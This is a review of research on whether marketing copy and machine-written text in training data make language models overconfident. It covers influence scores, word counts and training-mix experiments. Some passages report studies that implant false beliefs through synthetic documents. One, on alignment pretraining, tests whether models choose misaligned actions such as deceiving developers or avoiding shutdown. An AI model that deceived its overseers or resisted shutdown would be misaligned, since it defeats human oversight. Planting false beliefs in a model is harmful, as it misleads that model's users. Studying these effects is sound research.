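A small calculation can stand in for the missing analysis. Suppose again that 40% of new steel bottles are dent-proof. Marketing pages always affirm the claim, and independent reviews, which are slightly too generous, affirm it half the time. If a model can't tell one bottle from another, or marketing from reviews, it learns the share of all pages that affirm the claim. With $m$ marketing pages and $r$ reviews, that is

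$$q = \frac{m + 0.5\,r}{m + r}.$$

| Marketing pages | Reviews | Probability learned | After 800 more marketing pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

In the first row, the model is already 50 percentage points too confident, and doubling the marketing adds only four more points. In the second row, the same 800 pages raise its overconfidence from 27 points to 51. In the third, they have little effect because 20,000 reviews dilute them. Added promotion therefore increases overconfidence most where there is little independent coverage and promotion doesn't yet dominate. A newly launched supplement with a handful of reviews fits that description, and a language model can write the 800 pages cheaply.

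The formula depends only on the ratio of marketing pages to reviews, so if both doubled, the model's confidence would stay the same. In this example, growth in AI-written marketing is a problem only if it outpaces independent writing about the same products.

The example is heavily simplified. Every page counts once, whatever its length, and pages that don't mention dents don't count. The model starts with no knowledge of steel and learns the share exactly. The example also works only if the model applies what it learned from statements on web pages to a user's question.

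Two papers offer some evidence on whether models match frequencies. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the number of times a fact appears strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) tests models that were fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of texts) on conflicting versions of the same facts. GPT-2 XL gave the two versions average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, compared with 0.66 for facts without a conflict. Three newer models split their probability even more evenly.

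Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, asked whether training favours the truth when right and wrong answers are equally common. He trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, so training somewhat favoured the correct solutions. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, models of four sizes gave the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter.

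Marketing claims resemble the consistent errors more than the random ones, because sellers all exaggerate in the same direction. If the result carries over from maths, pretraining alone won't filter these claims out. But it may not carry over. In another of Krestnikov's experiments with a single false rule, the correct solutions received 56% of the probability, and he has no measured explanation for the difference between the two results.

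### When the model can tell marketing from reviews

The least realistic assumption in the example is that the model can't recognise a sales page. Sales pages have a distinctive vocabulary, and a model can lower its loss by using it to tell them apart from reviews. With 800 marketing pages and 200 reviews, a model that pools all the pages can't get its average loss below 0.33. A model that predicts "dent-proof" with certainty on marketing pages and with probability 0.5 on reviews has a loss of 0 on the marketing pages and 0.69 on the reviews, for an average of 0.14. Minimising the loss, which led the model to copy the web's exaggeration in the example, therefore also trains it to distinguish which sources exaggerate.

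Such a model could write a boastful advert on request and remain cautious elsewhere. When asked about dents in a setting that resembled a review, it would give "dent-proof" a probability of 0.50, and adding more marketing pages to its training data would not change that figure. This possibility is the best reason to doubt that promotional text harms calibration.

The objection succeeds completely only if the model recognises nearly every marketing page. Suppose it recognises three quarters of them and treats the rest as reviews. The table gives the probability of "dent-proof" in a review-like setting.

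| Marketing pages and reviews | Source unknown | Source known | A quarter of marketing pages pass as reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 and 200 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,600 and 200 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 100 and 200 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 900 and 200 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Even a modest rate of confusion restores much of the effect, and there are two reasons to expect some. Text extraction removes many of the clearest cues, such as a shop's menu and "Add to cart" button, so what remains of a seller's blog post may look like any other article. Machine writing could also blur genres if a model's product guides, news items and encyclopedia entries all sound alike. This second reason is still conjecture. The Pew Research Center found that wording typical of AI is spreading, but Dolezal and colleagues found no significant convergence in style across new websites.

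It's also unclear which setting a user's question resembles. A review is one possibility, but many sellers publish pages of frequently asked questions, which pair questions with confident answers.

Models respond to cues about the source, though not always helpfully. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented biographies of 1,000 people, wrote conflicting versions in different styles, and fine-tuned Llama 2 on them. In short test sentences, the model gave the newspaper-style version a higher probability than the social-media-style version 60.7% of the time, and the correctly spelled version a higher probability than the poorly spelled one 59.5% of the time. The preference for newspaper style over social media style grew with model size in a separate series of models.

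Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour features of texts that agree with most other texts. On most subjects this would work against sellers who make unusual claims. But on a product few others write about, the sellers' pages are the majority, so models would favour pages that agree with them. Machine-written marketing is also well spelled and can easily adopt the style of a newspaper or a scientific report, so a preference for these features would help it more than it helped the clumsy spam of earlier years.

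Experiments with explicit labels give mixed results. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) reports that models absorb more from a source that has proved reliable. But Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that models can come to believe claims from documents that flag those claims as false.

### Local and global miscalibration

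Any damage promotional text does to calibration could be local or global. *Local miscalibration* affects the promoted products and topics. For example, the model might assign too high a probability to the claim that a bottle is dent-proof or that a supplement improves sleep. *Global miscalibration* affects the model's confidence on unrelated questions, such as the capital of a country or the date of a battle.

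The theory predicts overconfidence only on the questions that the marketing addresses, and only to the extent that the model fails to discount marketing. On an unrelated question, the best probability for each answer is still the share of the relevant text that supports it, and eight hundred new pages about bottles don't change that share. The same reasoning applies to wording. If sales pages use "definitely" often and encyclopedias rarely do, a model gets the lowest loss by keeping the word for sales pages.

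A standard test could easily miss overconfidence that is limited to a narrow topic. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 test questions concern promoted products, and a model is 50 points overconfident on those and perfectly calibrated on the rest. Its expected calibration error (ECE) would be at most 0.005. The theory is also weaker for narrow topics. Nakkiran and colleagues note that a model is calibrated on a particular set of test questions only if simple corrections to its confidence can't lower the loss on that set, not just on the training text overall. They consider this plausible for subjects that make up a reasonable part of the corpus, but the dent resistance of steel bottles makes up too little of it.

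Fine-tuning experiments show that machine-written text can strongly affect what a model believes about specific claims. For *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) took 24 false claims and, for each one, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 machine-written documents supporting the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that the drug Relyvrio had shown strong trial results and won unanimous backing for its approval in the US. The approval was in fact controversial, and the drug was later withdrawn. Models usually kept their belief in plausible false claims even when another model argued against them, but beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a wrong law of gravity, were more fragile. The more probable a model found the false claim before training, the better the training worked.

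Most exaggerated product claims are plausible, and the model usually has little knowledge that contradicts them, so they should be among the easier falsehoods to teach it. But few products have 40,000 pages repeating one claim, and independent pages would contradict some of the claims.

Promotional text can cause global miscalibration only if training on it also changes how the model handles other subjects. This is possible because the model uses the same parameters for every subject. A model with limited capacity might learn a more assertive style overall instead of a separate style for each genre. Slocum and colleagues saw some spillover when they trained on the false documents alone. When asked how US regulators usually evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, a model brought up Relyvrio and its supposed success. Mixing in ordinary web pages made this less common. *Narrow Finetuning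 Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also reports that adding unrelated text reduces the bias that narrow training leaves inside a model. Pretraining mixes marketing with text on every other subject, so spillover from marketing should be weaker than in these experiments.

Sutradhar and Roger found that training a model on false text about one subject can change its probabilities on others. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. They then asked whether various things were real or fictional and measured the probability each version gave to the word "real". The trained models separated real things less clearly from well-known fictions such as Hogwarts and from newly invented names such as the Ondari River. This change didn't show up in scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The experiment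 didn't measure calibration, and its training was far more concentrated than any web crawl.

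## Tracing expressed confidence back to training documents

Fine-tuning experiments start with a text and look for a change in the model. Researchers can also start with a confident answer from an existing model and search its training data for the documents that contributed to it. If these searches often turned up sales pages, that would support the claim that marketing text makes models overconfident. No known study has searched for sales pages this way. The closest study traces stated confidence to individual documents of any kind.

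### What counts as influence

The influence of a training document is the difference it made to the trained model. Researchers could measure it by training one model on all the data and another without that document, then comparing the two. Repeating this for billions of documents would take too much compute, so they estimate the difference from gradients. The gradient for a text is a list of numbers, one per parameter, showing how the loss on that text would change if that parameter changed slightly. If two texts have similar gradients, a training step that lowers the loss on one also tends to lower it on the other.

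Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard estimate, called an *influence function*. For a training document $d$ and a test text $t$, it is

$$I(d, t) = \nabla L(t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d).$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss, and the matrix $H$ describes how the gradients change as the parameters move. $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is far too large to invert for a language model. Some methods approximate it, and those that need the least compute leave it out and compare the two gradients directly.

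### How TracVC works

*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) uses the approach that takes the least compute. The paper applies its method, TracVC (Tracing Verbalized Confidence), mainly to OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the training data.

To begin, the researchers ask the model a question and tell it to give only the answer, then ask for the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the answer is correct. A model asked when the invented town of Harwick opened its first tram line might reply "1904" and then "0.95".

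The researchers then run two keyword searches of the training data. The first uses the question and answer to find ten *content-related* documents, such as pages about Harwick's trams. The second uses the request for a probability and the model's reply to find ten *confidence-related* documents, which share words such as "probability" and "correct" with the request but needn't mention Harwick. Both searches rank documents with BM25, a standard formula that gives the most weight to rare words shared with the query. The researchers search the pretraining and post-training data separately.

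They then score each document $d$ by the cosine similarity between two gradients:

$$\psi(d) = \frac{g_d \cdot g_t}{\lVert g_d \rVert\, \lVert g_t \rVert}.$$

The first gradient, $g_d$, comes from the document. The second, $g_t$, comes from the whole exchange: the question, the answer, the request for a probability and the stated probability. The score is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. To save computing power, the researchers take gradients only for the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token as it enters the network.

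Finally, they compare every content-related document with every confidence-related one. If $T_i$ and $F_i$ are the two sets of documents for question $i$, the content-over-confidence ratio is

$$\text{ccr} = \frac{\sum_i \#\{(d, f) : \psi(d) > \psi(f)\}}{\sum_i \#\{(d, f) : \psi(d) < \psi(f)\}}, \qquad d \in T_i,\; f \in F_i.$$

Ten documents of each kind make 100 pairs. If the content-related document has the higher score in 60 pairs and the lower score in 40, the ratio is 1.5.

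### A ratio below 1

Xia and colleagues ran the method on 4,817 questions from five collections. The table gives the ratios for the assistant version of each OLMo model.

| | OLMo2-13B | OLMo2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining documents | 0.75 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Post-training documents | 0.80 | 1.72 | 1.22 |
| Both combined | 0.78 | 1.42 | 1.16 |
| Share of pairs in which content scores higher | 44% | 59% | 54% |
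| Both combined, stated probability left out | 0.75 | 1.41 | 1.17 |

A ratio below 1 means that generic documents about probabilities scored higher than documents about the question in more than half of the pairs. Xia and colleagues suggest that OLMo2-13B may therefore have learned how to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. This would make the marketing hypothesis more plausible, because wording habits learned from one genre could spread to answers on any subject. Even for OLMo2-13B, however, the content-related document scored higher in 44% of pairs, so the difference is smaller than the ratio may make it seem.

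A more basic doubt is that the scores may not help explain why the model stated a particular probability. When the researchers left that probability out of the exchange, the ratios hardly changed, as the last row of the table shows. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also suggests that the scores barely depend on the number the model stated. The rest of the exchange is the question, the answer and a fixed request, so a document might score highly simply because it resembles the request.

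The result for OLMo2-13B also depends on how one summarises the scores. Its content-related documents had higher influence on average but scored lower in most pairwise comparisons, which can happen if one group's scores are more spread out.

It's also unclear whether the training data explain the difference between models. Xia and colleagues tested 11 versions of four models, including one based on Llama 3.1, at different stages of post-training. The later stages generally didn't move a model's ratio across 1, so the researchers suspect that pretraining determines which side it falls on. But according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the two OLMo2 models were trained on the same pretraining mix, the larger on 5 trillion tokens and the smaller on 4 trillion. The amount of confident text in that mix can't by itself explain why one ratio is 0.75 and the other 1.12. The researchers propose that larger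 models may be more sensitive to style, but one 13-billion-parameter model isn't enough to establish a trend.

For the OLMo2 models, the searches may also have returned documents that were never in the training data. Xia and colleagues searched an existing index of the Dolma v1.7 dataset for every OLMo model's pretraining data. But *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that 3.71 trillion of the roughly 3.9 trillion tokens in OLMo2's pretraining mix are web pages from DCLM-Baseline. Only smaller collections, such as academic papers and Wikipedia, came from Dolma. Some web pages are probably in both datasets, since both draw on Common Crawl. Searching Dolma instead of DCLM could matter a good deal for marketing text, because DCLM's quality classifier may have removed sales pages that Dolma kept.

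Most importantly for the marketing hypothesis, TracVC does not classify any document as promotional. Its confidence search is probably biased against adverts, because a page that calls a bottle "proven" and "guaranteed" shares far fewer words with a request for a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 than a statistics exercise does. To test the hypothesis, researchers would also have to search for sales language and label the documents they found, perhaps with the commercial-bias labels that Idahl and colleagues developed.

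### How far to trust influence scores

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores find the right documents when those documents are already known. They trained small GPT-2-style models on a full text collection, and again without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction. They then looked at cases that only the model trained on the full collection got right. A good method should rank the removed sentences among the most influential in those cases.

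They compared three methods, and the one that leaves out $H$, as TracVC does, was consistently the weakest. Even with the better methods, at most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, and the figure was 26% for models trained on Wikipedia. For the Wikipedia models, one of the stronger methods mostly returned sentences that mentioned only one part. Some of these were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and fragments made up 22% of its results overall. The researchers attribute the fragments to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Cosine similarity scales gradients in the same way, so TracVC could have the same problem.

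A document that mentions only Paris may still have helped the model learn about France, so not all of these results are mistakes. Most of the grammatical examples that lacked the target construction contained something related to it. But the experiment shows that a partial resemblance can produce a high score. A high-scoring document in TracVC might therefore share a format or a keyword with the exchange but have little to do with the model's confidence.

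Part of the difficulty is that the scores depend on a single test text. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this favours documents with similar wording, even when the behaviour of interest is much broader. The researchers replace the test text with a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a concept, such as "evil". In their experiments, half of each fine-tuning dataset was harmful or wrong, for example bad medical advice. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the models substantially less "evil". With a similar direction for confidence, researchers could trace a general tendency to sound sure instead of the response to one fixed request.

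The retraining step makes that result convincing. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed data or changed its weight. Xia and colleagues did no retraining, and they describe individual scores as noisy. Their scores can suggest which documents to test, but finding out whether those documents mattered requires removing them and retraining the model.

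### Imitation or self-assessment

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that a model's internal assessment of its answer considerably affects the confidence it states, at least in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. This suggests that stated confidence is not just imitated wording. They copied the model's internal activity at the line break after an answer it was unsure of, and inserted it at the same point after an answer it was sure of. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The activity at that point also explained a good deal of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

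The two accounts may be compatible. A model could assess its answers internally and still learn from text which numbers people attach to which degree of certainty. If its training text mostly contained figures such as 95% and 100%, it might state a high number even when its internal assessment was only moderately confident. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like such a tendency. In two assistants with about 3 billion parameters, largely the same internal components inflated stated confidence whatever the questions were about. For the Qwen model, eight of the ten most important components on one set of questions were also in the top ten on the other two sets. The result doesn't show where the tendency came from, because both models had been through post-training, which could have produced it without marketing text.

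The wording of a model's reasoning may also affect the numerical confidence it gives. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that suppressing certain phrases in a model's written reasoning changed its stated confidence. If marketing text made a model use more boosters while reasoning, its stated confidence might rise, but no known study has tested this.

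### Comparing word frequencies

A simpler approach is to compare how often models and people use expressions of confidence, without tracing individual documents. Ulmer and colleagues counted percentages and epistemic markers (their term for hedges, boosters and similar expressions) in 10,000 news articles, 1,000 scientific papers, 50,000 Reddit comments and 500 books. The frequencies of both differed between genres. The number 100 was exceptionally common in news articles, often in quotations from people expressing absolute certainty, while 50 was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers.

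They then asked six commercial models 100 questions in each of a range of subjects and compared the markers in the answers with those in the four collections. They measured the agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

$C$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and $D$ is the number in opposite orders. If "may" is more common than "undoubtedly" in both news articles and model answers, that pair adds one to $C$. For markers, $\tau$ was between 0.33 and 0.53, depending on the collection. If we ignore ties, this means 67% to 77% of pairs were in the same order. For percentages, the agreement was weaker and more variable, with $\tau$ between 0.06 and 0.47.

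These correlations would be expected if models pick up the wording of confidence from their training text. But Ulmer and colleagues point out that they don't know whether the four collections were in the models' training data. Another explanation is that a ranking based on common words would correlate with almost any sample of English. The list of markers includes everyday words such as "will", "must", "may" and "can", which often don't indicate the writer's confidence, as in "the shop will open on Monday". Comparing the models' answers with human answers to the same questions would show how much of the agreement is specific to training.

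Genre also affected the models' own answers. Ulmer and colleagues asked the same 250 trivia questions in different imagined settings. In a neutral setting, most models either expressed no confidence or expressed it in only one way, with words or percentages. When playing a citizen answering a monarch, they almost always expressed confidence and often used both. This supports the possibility that a model uses the tone of sales copy only when writing sales copy. But the models may simply have been following their role description, since the citizen was supposed to make a good impression.

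Comparisons between languages provide somewhat better evidence of learning from text, because the model stays the same. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4o's markers broadly followed the documented norms of each language. Boosters made up 80% of its markers in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English, whereas 59% of its markers in Japanese were hedges. A general preference for common English words can't explain that pattern. But the researchers had shown the model example answers first, which may have shaped its wording, and it could have learned the same norms from post-training data. Comparing languages also can't separate the effect of adverts from that of other text.

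### What "100%" means to a model

The idea that models imitate human expressions of confidence without grasping their literal meaning goes back at least to *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023). They added 50 expressions, such as "I'm certain it's" and "maybe it's", to trivia prompts and let the model complete the answer. GPT-3's accuracy averaged 40% after expressions of certainty and 47% after expressions of uncertainty. On one set of questions, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". The gap was smaller for GPT-4, which averaged 79% after expressions of certainty and 82% after expressions of uncertainty.

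Numbers had a similar effect. Accuracy usually peaked when the prompt expressed between 70% and 90% confidence, and fell when it expressed 100%. These experiments measured how confidence in the prompt affects accuracy, not how well calibrated a model's own stated confidence is. They are relevant here because Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Pile, a large public collection of training text.

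In the part of the Pile that comes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they counted a short list of phrases.

| Phrases per million words | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Boosters | 280 | 104 |
| Boosters without "I know" | 34 | 35 |
| Hedges | 222 | 436 |
| Hedges without "I think" | 60 | 134 |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that models associate certainty with people asking questions and uncertainty with people answering them. The counts support this explanation for hedges, which are about twice as common in answers even when the most frequent phrase is excluded. However, the difference in boosters comes entirely from "I know". People asking for help often use this phrase to introduce what they already understand, as in "I know how to sort a list, but ...", so it may not express any certainty about the answer.

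The researchers ruled out one rival explanation by showing that accuracy didn't depend on how unusual a phrase was to the model, but others remain open. Much of the loss in accuracy came from phrases such as "We realize it's", which may have disrupted the task because it is an odd way to begin an answer to a trivia question. The Pile is also only a stand-in for GPT-3's training data, since OpenAI released GPT-3 before the Pile existed.

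Percentages in the Pile spike at 50%, 95% and 100%, with smaller peaks at other round numbers. This could bias a model towards a few figures when it states its confidence. But Zhou and colleagues also read 100 uses of "100%" in questions and answers, excluding those in computer code. In 44 of them the writer negated the phrase, as in "not always 100% reliable", and only three expressed complete certainty. The number of times "100%" appears in a corpus is therefore a poor measure of how much confidence the corpus expresses. This also applies to sales pages, where "100%" may describe a product's material, such as the cotton in a shirt.

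## Experiments that change the training mix

Word counts and influence scores can suggest that marketing text causes overconfidence, but confirming it requires changing the training text and measuring the result. No known experiment has varied the amount of AI-written sales copy, human-written adverts or other text full of boosters in the training mix and then measured calibration or hedging.

None of the closest experiments measures how marketing text affects calibration. Some measure calibration but train models on machine-written exercises. Others train them on adverts, exaggerated posts or state-scripted news, but measure accuracy, behaviour or opinions instead of confidence.

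### Machine-written text and calibration

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared human-written and machine-written training text. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a Meta base model with 7 billion parameters, separately on two collections of instructions and responses. An OpenAI model wrote the first, Alpaca, and volunteers wrote the second, OpenAssistant Conversations. The samples were of equal size, and the researchers trained on each for three passes.

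They then measured the ECE of the answer probabilities on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering multiple-choice questions. Training on machine-written examples hurt calibration more than training on human-written ones. On the multiple-choice questions, the model trained on human-written examples was better calibrated than the original after one pass, but its calibration quickly got worse with further passes.

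The two collections differ in variety as well as authorship. Alpaca grew out of 175 human-written tasks, so many of its 52,000 examples resemble each other, whereas thousands of people contributed to OpenAssistant. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca's lack of variety is what harmed calibration. They showed that its responses are more tightly clustered in meaning, but they describe their explanation as mostly intuition. A narrow set of human-written examples might have harmed calibration just as much. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found no earlier work on how variety of wording relates to stated confidence or calibration, so there is little other research to check this against. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues' experiment as showing that synthetic data is a main driver of miscalibration, but one pair of datasets is not enough to support that claim.

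It's also doubtful that the result carries over to web crawls. The damage grew with each pass over the data, and it was slight when the researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Both observations suggest that the model overfitted a small dataset. A model has less opportunity to overfit marketing pages in a crawl, because they are mixed with a vast amount of other text. If variety matters, the greater risk would come from thousands of product pages that one model wrote from similar prompts.

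Du and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, a family of open models, on tasks such as maths and factual questions, then had each fine-tuned model write new examples. They mixed these with the original examples, varying the machine-written share from 0% to 50%, and trained the model again. Most of their results come from the version with 6.9 billion parameters.

With 30% machine-written examples, the ECE on maths problems rose from 0.08 to 0.14, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 5 to 11 percentage points. Du and colleagues conclude that calibration gets worse before accuracy does, but they report two different accuracies for the same model and 30% mix. Average confidence is accuracy plus the gap, so the meaning of the result depends on which accuracy is used.

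| | Before | After, using one reported accuracy | After, using the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.1% | 23.8% | 19.3% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 5 points | 11 points | 11 points |
| Implied average confidence | 29.1% | 34.8% | 30.3% |

If the accuracy was 23.8%, the model became more confident without becoming less accurate, but if it was 19.3%, the model mostly became less accurate and its confidence hardly changed. The paper is also inconsistent about the safe share of machine-written text. Its formula gives about 15% for this model, but the paper states a limit of about 23%. The reported ECE figures compare the model before and after an extra round of fine-tuning, which could raise the error by itself, as Zhu and colleagues found.

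Even if the figures are right, this experiment mainly tests the effect of training on errors. The researchers deliberately didn't check the machine-written examples, and the model that wrote them could solve only 24% of the maths test problems, so many of its solutions were probably wrong. Wrong solutions are more like false product claims than boastful wording, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model learns from accurate text with an overconfident tone.

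The share of machine-written text in a training mix is a poor guide to its effect unless the quality of that text is also known. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that good pretraining mixes contain about 30% synthetic text when that text consists of rephrased documents. Du and colleagues found significant losses in accuracy at the same share, but their synthetic text consisted of unchecked exercises and was used in fine-tuning.

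Zhou and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of wording, though they didn't change the pretraining data. They tried to teach GPT-3 to express certainty or uncertainty along with its own answers. Its answers were no more likely to be correct when it expressed certainty. However, its probabilities were more concentrated on a few answers when it used boosters than when it used hedges. If wording and answer probabilities tend to change together, training text with many boosters could affect both, but this experiment shows only that they are associated.

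### Training on adverts and exaggeration

In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained a model almost entirely on commercial text. A classifier had labelled each document in a web collection by *register*, or type of text, and the researchers trained a separate model from scratch on each register. The commercial model's register, "informational persuasion", consists of adverts and commercial sites. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and was trained on up to 100 billion tokens. The researchers then averaged each model's accuracy over nine multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, common sense and general knowledge.

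| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best combination (instructions, descriptions and opinion) | 47.5% |
| Random sample of the whole collection | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of things or people | 45.2% |
| Opinion, including reviews | 44.7% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Adverts and commercial sites | 39.3% |
| Machine translation | 37.4% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

Guessing would score about 31%, given the number of options in each benchmark. The model trained on commercial text therefore learned something, but much less than the model trained on a random sample, and it did worse than guessing on the harder of two science tests.

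Low accuracy doesn't by itself mean poor calibration. Myntti and colleagues did not measure confidence, although the same tests could have provided it.

Their design also differs from a real crawl, where commercial text is only part of the mix. They tested several combinations of registers, but none included commercial text. The random sample contains it in its natural proportion, and the model trained on that sample outperformed those trained on any single main register, so some commercial text is compatible with reasonable accuracy. A useful follow-up would be to add increasing amounts of commercial text to the best combination and measure both accuracy and ECE. The collection already contains about 421 billion tokens labelled as commercial. The label covers both human-written and machine-written text, so researchers would also need a detector to study AI-written adverts.

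An experiment with social media posts did vary the amount of exaggerated text. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of four existing assistants, of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on posts from Twitter (now X). They defined junk posts in two ways. The first definition covered short posts with more than 500 likes, replies and reposts, and the comparison group was long posts with none. The second covered posts that GPT-4o-mini classified as having superficial content, such as exaggerated claims, or an attention-seeking style, such as clickbait and capitalised phrases like "TODAY ONLY". GPT-4o-mini's labels matched human judgements 76% of the time.

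The researchers also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on different proportions of junk and control posts. They then gave it 5,000 instruction examples and tested it on difficult school science questions, asking it to reason before answering. The model had scored 77.2% without any of the posts.

| Share of junk | Accuracy after popular short posts | Accuracy after exaggerated or attention-seeking posts |
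|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 20% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| 80% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 67.7% |

Exaggerated posts resemble marketing text more closely than popular short posts do, and they did less harm. They lowered accuracy by about nine points when the model trained on nothing else, but the loss disappeared when control posts made up a fifth of the mix. Other text makes up far more than a fifth of a crawl, so if confidence behaved like accuracy, ordinary amounts of marketing text would do little damage. Confidence might be more sensitive, but these tests can't show whether it is.

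The researchers also gave the models a multiple-choice personality test. Its narcissism score, the outcome closest to boastfulness, more than doubled after training on popular short posts, from 21.9 to 47.0. The score was slightly lower after training on only exaggerated posts (20.9) than after training on none (24.2). This last result does not support the idea that a model picks up a boastful character from boastful text, although a personality score is a poor substitute for measuring confidence in factual answers.

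After training on popular short posts, the model also skipped reasoning altogether in 84% of its wrong answers. This could matter for verbal confidence because an answer without reasoning may sound more certain than one that works through alternatives, but the researchers didn't test how readers perceived the answers. Even after further training on 50,000 instruction examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk text, accuracy on the science questions remained 17.3 points below the original model's. This suggests that later training doesn't always remove the effects of bad text, although the posts were concentrated at the end of these models' pretraining.

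### Text that promotes a subject

State propaganda, like advertising, tries to make its subject look good. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model's answers more favourable to that subject. They further pretrained separate copies of Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model trained on little Chinese text, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news articles scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. They then gave each copy the same standard English-language post-training.

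After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave answers to questions in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. All three training sets made the answers more favourable, but scripted articles had the largest effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the version trained on scripted news rejected the description and referred to "people's democracy".

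The comparison between scripted and other state-controlled news is particularly relevant to marketing. The topics and dates match, so the difference probably comes from how the articles present their subject. A similar experiment could compare sellers' pages with independent reviews of the same products. The result also fits the expectation that promotion has the most influence where the training data contains little else on the subject.

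A model's answers can become more favourable without becoming more confident. The model could move from "yes" to "no" and be equally sure of both. On a factual question with a known answer, such a shift would raise the probability of a false answer and could make the model overconfident on that subject. But Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the answers were, not how the model's confidence compared with its accuracy. Their result therefore supports an effect on what a model asserts about the subject the text covers, but doesn't show that promotional text changes its confidence on unrelated questions.

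### Text that describes how an assistant behaves

Pretraining text can also influence how a model acts in situations that the text doesn't mention. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about misaligned AI systems makes it behave like them. An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers didn't intend, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI behaviour.

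All four models were trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. The first model had the ordinary mix, which already contains stories and articles about dangerous AI. For the second, the researchers removed most text about AI. For the other two, they added machine-written documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens and described AI systems choosing either misaligned or aligned actions. These documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

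The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with one aligned and one misaligned action. The added documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, so these show whether the effect spreads to new situations. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
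|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about aligned AI had a large effect, including on questions they didn't cover. Documents about misaligned AI added only six points on the matching questions and none on the others. Random choice between the two options would give 50%, so even the model trained on documents about misaligned AI had no clear preference for misaligned actions.

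The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on the ordinary mix. The effect of pretraining therefore persisted, although the gap was smaller than before post-training.

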